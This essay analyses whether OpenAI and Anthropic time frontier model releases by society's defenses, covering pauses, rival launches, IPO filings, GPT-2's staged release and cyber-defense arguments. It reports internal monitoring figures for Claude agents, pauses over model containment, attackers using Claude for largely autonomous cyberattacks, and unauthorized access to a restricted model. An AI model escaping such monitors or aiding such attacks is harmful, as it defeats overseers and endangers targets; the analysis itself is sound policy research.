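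The capacity shortage can't explain the August pause, which came before Astra's launch created the extra demand. It could have made the September pause an easier decision, but safety was probably the main reason. That pause began on the day of a specific incident, and OpenAI threw away a training run, which would be an expensive way to save capacity. Siddiqui also connected OpenAI's new caution to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers, and such pressure may well have affected how strongly the company reacted.

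OpenAI confirmed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra at an awkward time, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But Beaumont noted that The Wall Street Journal had reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

Anthropic's critics can point to the Associated Press headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The company was asking the industry to slow down while its own models improved about twice as fast as before. Occasional pauses do little to offset that speedup. A developer that doubled its speed and then stopped for one month each year would still make as much progress in a year as it previously made in 22 months.

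Amodei had openly acknowledged the acceleration, and it was the first reason he gave for pacing. He defends continuing by arguing that the steps that would really slow the industry require other companies and governments to act too. OpenAI similarly argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. These arguments have some merit, but they also mean that the companies give up little by making the pledges. The one step Anthropic took alone in September, letting evaluators watch its work, doesn't by itself slow anything down. Its November pause in releasing new advanced models went further, though a pause in general release needn't slow training or internal use.

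In reply to doubts about Anthropic's motives, Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He concedes that being the leading company speeds up the field, even if it also gives Anthropic more influence over how rivals behave.

The redactions are harder to judge from outside. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason would be equally good for a company that wants the industry to slow down and one that wants to protect its commercial secrets. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also supported journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

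In the formal models, better defenses can speed up a developer only if caution was already holding it back. OpenAI's pauses meet that requirement, whatever the mix of motives. But OpenAI was cautious about whether it could contain and control its own models, so stronger defenses elsewhere, such as more secure hospitals, would not have shortened either pause. This could change as containment improves. A developer that trusted its training environment would have less to fear from its models before release, and a larger share of the remaining risk would come from what customers might do with them afterwards. Society's defenses can do much more about that kind of harm.

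## Competition, investors and capability milestones

Better defenses can't bring a release forward if its date is set by something other than caution, such as a rival's launch, the company's bills or the end of a training run. Executives have cited rivals as a reason for moving faster, but none of the OpenAI and Anthropic launches described so far came with a comparable statement about vaccines or patched software.

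### Releases that followed a rival's

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning through hard problems. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases", presenting the new competitor as a reason to speed up. It is harder to find a release that came sooner. OpenAI launched a small reasoning model called o3-mini on January 31, but Altman had said on January 17, before R1 was out, that it would ship in a couple of weeks. His later post named no product, so he may have meant other releases.

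More evidence is available about GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and it topped industry leaderboards. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, he told employees to delay plans for ChatGPT advertisements and work on improving the models. Sun (2025) summarized a report in The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had then moved the release of GPT-5.2 up from later in December to December 9. The model came out on December 11.

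OpenAI's executives described the launch differently. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told reporters GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. Both accounts could be true. The ten days between the memo and the launch were too few to train a frontier model, so Gemini 3 can't be why GPT-5.2 existed, but it could have led OpenAI to finish and ship the model sooner. Any such effect was small, because a launch planned for "later in December" can have moved forward by 20 days at most.

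The threat also turned out to be smaller than it had looked. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. If the reports are right, an overestimate of a rival was enough to move a frontier release by days or weeks. (Google had its own code red three years earlier, over ChatGPT, as Goldman (2025) recalled.)

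If a company can move a release date by up to three weeks at short notice, its schedule has some slack. In principle, better defenses could also let it release sooner, but only if it had planned to spend that time addressing misuse. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reported that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the launch to develop the model further. That sounds like a concern about the model's quality, which better defenses, such as patched hospital software, would not improve.

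### Safety tests that shrank from months to days

Competition can reduce caution directly by shortening safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's eight sources, who were familiar with the process, linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

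The two sides mostly agree that testing got shorter but disagree about why. Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the change, since questions that once took people weeks can take software an afternoon. It is a less convincing explanation for why outside testers got less time, because they need time to discover dangers that nobody has yet written a test for. Settling the matter would require comparing what testers found in the short period with what they found later in the same model. Neither side's explanation involves society's defenses. In its reply, OpenAI did not argue that it needed less testing because the world had become better at absorbing mistakes.

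### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Its prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, picked out those most relevant to the speed of development. Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. It also warned that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

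Anthropic has committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Reported totals differ widely, presumably because people count different things. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the lowest figure, Mills cited $750 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cited roughly $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their use fairly quickly. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could default on other agreements and lose access to the computers it needs.

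Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. Even the lowest total equals more than eight years of revenue at that quarterly level. Anthropic therefore needs years of further growth, which it is unlikely to achieve by selling the same models while its competitors improve theirs.

A single delay is much easier to afford. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch, to find out whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. Here is a rough version for Anthropic. Suppose the delay stops all growth for a quarter in which revenue would otherwise have risen by another 45 percent. The company loses about $7.6 billion in sales. Mowshowitz reports that it has $131 billion on hand, so the loss would come to about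 6 percent of its cash. (A real delay could cost more if customers left for good, or less if the existing models kept selling.)

So the need for funding probably affects the average pace over several years more than it affects any particular release date. Anthropic could delay one release by three months for better safeguards, or for hospitals to patch their software, without running out of cash. But if it delayed every release that long while its rivals moved at full speed, it could not expect to keep paying for its computers.

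It's also unclear how outside shareholders would make Anthropic hurry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and is held by a company the co-founders control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects. Impatient investors can't vote the directors out, but they can sell their shares, which would lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money or pay employees in stock.

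Investors who want more caution don't have much power either. Sharma points out that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of a certain class of votes for a year. Whether to delay a model is mostly up to management, the board and the trust. According to the filing, though, investors should expect some delays. Before each release, a team at Anthropic analyzes whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then postpone the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use.

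*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover. Insurance is one of society's defenses in the broad sense, because it pays for repairs after an attack. Anthropic treats the weakness of that defense as a cost to itself. If insurers could cover such a loss, shareholders would have less reason to want a slow and careful launch, unless the insurers charged more for careless launches.

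None of the passages that Mills, Nolan and Sharma discuss presents stronger defenses as a reason to release models faster. That isn't strong evidence about how Anthropic makes decisions, because lawyers write risk factors to warn investors about losses. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else.

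### How progress inside a company can set the date

A company can also choose a launch date without considering rivals or the outside world. Suppose it books a data center for a training run that ends in May. The model then needs two months of further training and tests, so the company launches it in July. Each month of delay after that would hurt the company, because it has already paid for the chips and the model is losing its advantage.

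Suppose a new model leads by 4 points on a benchmark where the best score rises by 1 point a month. The lead lasts four months, so a month's delay uses up a quarter of it. If progress doubles to 2 points a month, the lead lasts two months and the same delay uses up half. When progress is faster, a developer loses a larger share of its lead by waiting, even if the model is equally dangerous.

Progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming around April 2024. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a rival a couple of points behind might be equally capable. A company can still advertise such a lead, and has a reason to do so quickly.

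AI-assisted research may be the most powerful of these internal forces. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If so, a model's most valuable use is inside the company, which can keep using the model while withholding it from the public.

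Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on how much research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Two news articles give more detail: *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, and *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), from EconoTimes.

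| Measure at Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude led | February | Under 1% |
| AI research and development that Claude led | August | About 26% |
| Work in which Claude was at least a collaborator | August | Over 90% |
| Work that Claude did with no human involvement | August | None |
| Agents' actions that a monitor blocked in advance | August | About 1 in 47,000 |
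| Transcripts that software flagged for a closer look | Each week | About 100,000 |
| Flagged transcripts that went to a human reviewer | Each week | About 50 |
| Share of research computing power used for safety | July 13–20 | About 6% |
| Share used for research driven by AI | July 13–20 | About 12% |

To get the first figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of it was automated. The result would be too high if Claude overrated its own contribution. Such overrating is less likely to explain the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, provided that Anthropic graded both months in the same way.

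If the 26 percent of the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). To reach the doubling that METR estimated, the remaining work would also have to take about a third less time, which is plausible if Claude helps with nearly all of it. Safety research gets 6 percent of the computing power but could have a much larger share of the staff, because Anthropic says that it usually needs less computing than training does.

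Anthropic wrote that it would expect the numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing, so it openly treats other companies' behavior as an influence on its internal pace. All three measures cover only what happens inside the company and can't show whether outside defenses matter too. If Anthropic published them every quarter, though, a fall in the safety share soon after a big improvement in national cyber defenses might mean that the company was leaving more of the work to others.

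The company's official milestones are internal in the same way. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the day before Anthropic announced it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, it judged in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model itself did not meet it. Zinner thinks both can be true, since one statement is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Neither judgment, as stated, depended on how well protected the world was.

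A developer can warn that society is unprepared without making its own pace depend on society's readiness. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that AI able to build its successors could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". But the company said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Institutions' lack of preparation helps explain why a pause might be a good idea, while Anthropic's participation would depend on its competitors.

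### Telling a reaction from a coincidence

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 just 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, but launches are now so frequent that many will fall close together by chance. If five developers each release a major model about every 90 days, at random, the probability that at least one of the other four will release something within 23 days of any one launch is about 64 percent. For a particular rival, it is about 23 percent. The evidence that OpenAI was reacting in December 2025 is therefore the memo and the reported change of plan, and the closeness of the dates adds very little.

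Developers may also move together because they are subject to the same influences. They buy chips from a few suppliers, so a new generation of hardware reaches several of them around the same time. They also learn from each other's methods. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with more reinforcement learning across the leading developers. If every developer takes about six months to adopt a new method, their releases will cluster even if none of them is reacting to a competitor's schedule.

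Changes of plan are the best way to distinguish a reaction to a competitor from the effect of a shared hardware cycle. A company's schedule should already account for the hardware cycle, whereas a reaction changes the schedule after a surprise. Reactions should also be strongest between companies that sell similar products. If Google unexpectedly releases a better chatbot, OpenAI has more reason to hurry than a developer that sells only to drug companies, though both may be waiting for the same chips.

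A statistical test of society's defenses would have to take all this into account. One simple version estimates the chance that a developer releases a model in a given week:

chance of release = baseline × exp(aR + bD + cH)

The baseline depends on how long ago the developer last released a model. R is 1 if a rival has launched in the past month, D is 1 if a relevant defense has recently improved, and H is 1 if the developer has recently gained a lot of computing power. Each is otherwise 0. The researchers estimate a, b and c from the record. If b is 0.2, a better defense makes a release about 22 percent more likely in any given week. If b is close to zero, defenses have no visible effect on timing.

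Choosing the defensive improvements would be the hardest part. Project Glasswing would be a poor choice, because Anthropic's model found many of the flaws that people then patched. A more capable model leads to both more patches and a launch, so patches and launches will tend to occur together even if neither the company nor its customers care about defenses. A law that made DNA screening compulsory on a fixed date would be much better, since no developer controls when a legislature votes. It would also allow a comparison between limits on biology and limits on hacking. If developers respond to screening, they should loosen their limits on biology after that date but not on hacking.

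Even a well-designed study could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a developer's releases are 90 days apart on average, with a standard deviation of 40 days, and researchers have 12 intervals from before a defense improved and 12 from after. The standard error of the difference is 40 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 16 days. The effect would have to be about 46 days, half the usual interval, for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. It would probably miss the 20 days or less that GPT-5.2 may have gained. Adding developers would help somewhat, but less than it seems to, because they share the same chips and respond to one another.

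Planned dates would be more informative than release dates. A company's internal calendar, with each change and the reason for it, could reveal a shift of a few days that the public record would not show. Anthropic has let outside evaluators see a good deal of internal data, so such a study may be possible.

### Delays that went against the pressure

Competition doesn't fully explain how developers set their pace. In August 2026, days after Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, OpenAI slowed Astra and paused some of its other work. A developer that simply matched its rivals would have kept going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares.

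Anthropic has also acted alone. In October, Mowshowitz interpreted its prospectus to mean that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, it would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. A few weeks later, the company paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause presumably reduces sales, and it came while investors were deciding what the company was worth.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The dispute was not about pace, but it is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for a principle, which makes it easier to believe that a safety delay could be sincere.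 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost, although he considers its safety culture inadequate for the problem.

Some of the pressure on developers favors caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior people had already left, including the head of safety systems and a former leader of its AI safety teams. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that loses them by being reckless may end up slower than one that waited. But Freedman said that market pressure will partly determine how long the efforts at caution last.

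Dario Amodei has built a strategy on this kind of pressure, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his second essay on pacing, he describes how it works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen something similar with customers and the media. He accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

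The mechanism is believable, and Amodei is in a good position to observe it, but he is also defending his own company's decision to build the technology. He gives no examples in the passage of practices that spread this way, and a company can become "interested" in a practice without committing resources to it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave security teams early access to models with strong hacking abilities. One company may have followed the other, but it is equally possible that each arrived at the same solution to a shared problem independently.

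The hiring mechanism should work best for practices that candidates can see and rivals can copy at little expense. Publishing a safety report is one such practice, but holding back a finished model for three months is not, because the rival would give up sales that Anthropic might then win. If such delays became a selling point, and companies tied them to how well defenders had prepared, competition would lead more companies to adjust their pace to society's defenses. A faster patching campaign could then lead several companies to release their models earlier.

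## Weak defenses as an argument for releasing sooner

Developers sometimes cite weak defenses as a reason to go faster, which is the reverse of risk compensation. But a company that wants to move fast when defenses are weak may want to just as much when they are strong, in which case its pace doesn't depend on defenses. It also matters whether the company's argument supports releasing a model to everyone or only to defenders, and whether it supports training the next model sooner.

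### GPT-2 and the origins of gradual release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI worried in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

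Gradual release began as a reason to wait, and the delay was partly meant to help society prepare. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, hoped that the nine months had given researchers time to reduce the risk of misuse and the public time to become more skeptical of what it read. In May, OpenAI had gone further, hoping that research on bias, detection and misuse would "give us the confidence to publish larger models in a timely manner". This tied the release date to defenses unusually directly, because better detection of machine-written text would have brought the release forward.

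Detection probably didn't decide the release date, though. OpenAI's first simple detector was right 88 percent of the time on text from the smallest model and only 74 percent on text from the largest. By November a better one reached about 95 percent, in tests with equal numbers of human and machine-written passages. But if 1 in 100 posts on a forum were machine-written, and the detector was wrong 5 percent of the time on both human and machine posts, only about one in six of the posts it flagged would be machine-written.

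Solaiman and colleagues said they couldn't draw strong conclusions about automated detection in the short run, but OpenAI released the model anyway. The company had found very little misuse, seen many good uses and learned from outside partners. Withholding the model was also becoming pointless, since students in Munich and at Brown University had already replicated it.

### Did releasing GPT-2 produce a defense?

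In one well-documented case, the early release of GPT-2 led to work on a defense, detecting machine-written text. One group trained the smallest public version to write convincing fake Yelp and Amazon reviews, then tested ways to catch them. Their best detector was 97 percent accurate on the Amazon reviews. In May, OpenAI also published a large collection of text from all four versions of GPT-2, which anyone could use to train a detector.

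Little of this required OpenAI to release the full model. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on text from larger models worked well on text from smaller ones, but detectors trained on smaller models' text worked less well on text from larger ones. Defenders therefore needed samples of the largest model's text, which they got six months before the model came out. Partners with special access also made useful discoveries. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that an existing detector missed most of the resulting model's output.

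That detector was a fake-news generator called GROVER. Its developers argued that publishing powerful generators would help defenders, because their largest model recognized text from the GROVER family 92 percent of the time. Solaiman and colleagues disagreed about the need for release. They accepted that release had benefits but replied that it also enables misuse. They had also found that a type of model not designed to generate text was a better detector than a version of GPT-2 of similar capacity.

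### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI later turned gradual release into a general strategy, which it calls iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition lets people adapt the economy, write regulations and decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety", because the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

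OpenAI's view of GPT-2 also changed. That document presents the 2019 decision as an example of "outsized caution". The original wording was a little harsher. A copy in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* describes the caution as "disproportionate to their apparent power". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

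OpenAI was already releasing GPT-2 in steps in 2019, so its later approach was less of a break than this suggests. The main change was in its default, from looking for evidence before taking the next step to treating release as the way to get that evidence. GPT-2's harmlessness is also weak evidence about the risks of models like Astra, which can attack well-protected systems largely on their own.

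Releasing models gradually is different from releasing them quickly. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to adapt to a new model, and a developer releases a much better one every three months. The hospitals stay four models behind, and if the developer doubles its speed, they will be eight behind. Releasing each model sooner lets hospitals start learning about it sooner, but it also gives criminals earlier access.

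*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) models this tradeoff. People can learn about a technology by using more of it, which might irreversibly spread something dangerous, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. Koh, an economist, finds that a regulator who doesn't know how a company learns does best in the worst case by setting an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in a given time. Someone can therefore believe that people learn from using a technology and still support a firm limit on its speed.

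OpenAI has accepted that society might need it to slow down. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if harms such as "empowering malicious actors" came to outweigh the benefits. It added that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if technical safety work didn't require it. Altman wrote in 2026 that there would be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety or "societal problems before proceeding further".

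According to these statements, OpenAI would slow down if society's defenses were weak enough and continue if they were better. Risk compensation requires this kind of sensitivity. But OpenAI didn't explain in them how it would measure society's readiness or how much would be enough, so it would be hard to tell whether the company had kept its word.

### "Crucial for cyber defense"

Anthropic has made a different argument, that defenders need strong models. In November 2025 it described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out largely autonomous cyberattacks. It defended continuing to develop and release such models on the grounds that the same abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers "also make it crucial for cyber defense" (quoted by Nielsen in *The AI Security Shakedown*).

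Nielsen thought this read like a product pitch. Anthropic earns money from both the model and the demand for protection against it, so there is good reason to be suspicious. The argument could still be right, but it justifies less than Anthropic used it for. A developer can give a hospital's security team access to a strong model without releasing it to the public. General release would reach small businesses and volunteers whom no vetting program would find, but it would also reach attackers.

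The companies' behavior in 2026 supports the narrower conclusion. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through Project Glasswing while withholding it from the public. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding and fixing exploitable flaws, with expanding access for trusted defenders. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* had already committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. OpenAI announced that money on September 3, the day it released Astra. If its main concern had been to give new groups of defenders a head start, starting months earlier would have made more sense.

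Fortune (2026) pointed out that limiting access to Mythos gave a single company unusual power. Altman likewise wants to prevent a few companies from controlling the most capable AI. This concern about who holds power is a serious argument for wide release, but it would apply however well protected the hospitals were.

Faster training helps defenders only if they are limited by their models' ability. In spring 2026 the limit was mostly patching, since Anthropic's model was finding flaws much faster than people could fix them. Suppose a model finds 300 serious flaws a month and maintainers can fix 100, so the backlog grows by 200 a month. A new model that finds twice as many would make it grow by 500. With the original model, doubling the number of fixes would slow the growth to 100. A model that wrote reliable patches might help with that, but so would more maintainers.

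In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. They argue that the head start will be wasted unless people also sort the flaws by importance, turn the findings into something defenders can use, and get the results to those who need them.

A diagram in OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* supports a similar conclusion. It has separate curves for the best models, the defenses that organizations use and the AI that is widely available. The curves are illustrative rather than measured. The curve for defenses stays flat until organizations adopt continuous automated defense, then climbs toward the curve for the best models. Until a hospital has adopted such a system, a better frontier model doesn't make it safer.

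### Speeding up defense without speeding up everything

Some proposals would accelerate defensive technology specifically. In 2025 Anthropic urged people to "accelerate defensive use of AI" and emphasized cyber skills while preparing Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is decent evidence that weak defenses influenced what Anthropic taught the model to do, but it doesn't show that they influenced how soon Anthropic released it.

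More than 100 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter asking for a "global surge in cyber defense". On biology, Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline. He wants agencies to prepare standards for replacing some slow experiments with AI simulations once the simulations work well enough, and thinks reforming biomedical approvals may help with biodefense.

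None of this requires a general-purpose model to arrive sooner, and not everyone who believes defenders need strong AI wants one to. OpenAI listed "pacing the frontier" right after empowering defenders in its October blueprint. In a November essay that called for slowing down, Amodei wrote that AI systems would probably be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI.

### Adaptation buffers

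A common argument for releasing a model is that others will soon have something similar. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from the same fact but reaches a different conclusion. She points out that the best AI keeps getting more expensive to train, while the cost of reproducing any particular capability falls quickly. Using AI is getting cheaper too, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a hacking job that needs $4,000 worth of AI today would need $100 worth in a year and $2.50 worth in two.

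Toner was responding to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. She thinks this can't work indefinitely, just as nuclear inspections couldn't if a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a related argument that even real nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, despite the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium.

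Instead, Toner wants society to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to people who would misuse it. In that time, governments could help power companies and hospitals rework their security, get the latest AI into defensive software and plan for recovery after a major attack. For biology, Toner suggests better DNA screening, broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and earlier detection of outbreaks. She offers these as examples and leaves the details to specialists.

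Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers could keep new frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases open equivalents. Preparation could also start earlier if researchers got better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose defenders need 10 months to prepare once they can see what a model does, and criminals will get a comparable open model in month 12, whatever the developer decides.

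| What the developer does | When defenders are ready | When criminals get the capability | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives defenders access immediately | Month 10 | Month 12 | 0 |
| Gives defenders access after six months | Month 16 | Month 12 | 4 |
| Tells nobody | Month 22 | Month 12 | 10 |
| Releases the model to everyone immediately, without safeguards | Month 10 | Month 0 | 10 |

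In this example, immediate release without safeguards leaves people exposed for as long as complete secrecy does. The approaching open model is a reason to speed up only defenders' access to the capability. A public version with good safeguards could be nearly as safe as the option in the first row while the safeguards held.

Training the model three months sooner might not give defenders three more months, because criminals might also get comparable capabilities sooner. Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, according to Just Security, partly by training on those models' outputs. If an earlier model lets others catch up three months earlier, defenders gain no extra time.

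### How long do defenders have?

Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months, according to a War on the Rocks article that calls 18 months optimistic. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either has similar models already or will have them in slightly less than a year. These estimates are for building such a model, so it might take longer before an ordinary criminal can use one.

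Methods of attack spread quickly too. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was using the method of running AI agents it had documented about ten months earlier, in November 2025. Access restrictions can also fail. Just Security reports that at least one group had already gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

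The November 2025 case is a good test of gradual release. Anthropic could study the attackers' methods and warn others because the attackers were using a model it had released. If Anthropic had kept Claude private, defenders might have learned about such attacks later, from a model that nobody was monitoring. But the warning didn't stop the method from spreading, and the release had given the attackers their tool.

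### When exposure outruns adaptation

Critics doubt that defenders can adapt in time. According to an article in War on the Rocks, even the most aggressive investment in defensive AI won't close the gap between attackers and defenders. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), an American government laboratory, compares trying to stay ahead of attackers through superior skill to running on a treadmill that AI has made faster. Legislation is also slow. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses".

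In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI compares the protections it wants society to build to those that developed around cars, such as seat belts. But the United States didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968, when cars had been common for decades. Society adapted, but only after many people had died. A similar delay could be much worse with an engineered pandemic, where one failure might kill millions.

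Some reply that attackers don't have a permanent advantage. War on the Rocks describes an established view among cybersecurity scholars that attackers succeed mainly because organizations manage their defenses badly, which they could change. OpenAI similarly blames insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. But it notes that these problems have persisted for decades, so it would be surprising if organizations fixed most of them in the next year. Anthropic expects AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers in the long run, which is plausible, but the critics are mostly worried about the next year or two.

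Toner accepts much of the objection. She is pessimistic about how society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to an AI takeover, because it has a lot of experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans.

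### Would strong defenses change the conclusion?

Suppose that by 2028 hospitals patch serious software flaws within a day and new vaccines take weeks to develop. A company that sincerely released sooner because defenses were weak should then feel less need to hurry.

Supporters of gradual release can argue for releasing a model whether society is poorly or well prepared. If it is poorly prepared, they can say that people need practice with AI, and if it is well prepared, that people can handle the next model. OpenAI's version depends on defenses only because OpenAI has promised to slow down if society can't keep up, and those promises would make it go faster as defenses improved.

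If society's defenses were stronger, the argument for releasing sooner to help defenders would be less urgent, but companies would have many other reasons to continue. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions cyber defense alongside scientific discoveries, new businesses and treatments for disease, then calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Removing cyber defense from that list would hardly change the conclusion. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says that even the statement's proposed limits on superintelligence could loosen as human abilities grow, so they don't commit OpenAI to slowing down once the world is better protected.

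Toner's argument depends the most on the facts, because there is much less reason to keep a capability from the public once defenders are ready. If better funding let the defenders in the table finish in month 6 instead of month 10, a developer following her advice could release the model four months earlier. Better defenses would then lead to earlier release, as in risk compensation. But Toner doesn't run an AI company, so her reasoning isn't evidence of how developers decide.

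After a wave of attacks on hospitals, a developer that was hurrying because defenders were struggling would get its best model to hospital security teams sooner, and would spend less on such programs as the attacks declined. It wouldn't need to speed up its public releases. If it instead cited the attacks to bring forward a launch for everyone, and kept the same schedule after the hospitals were safe, the attacks were probably never its reason for hurrying.
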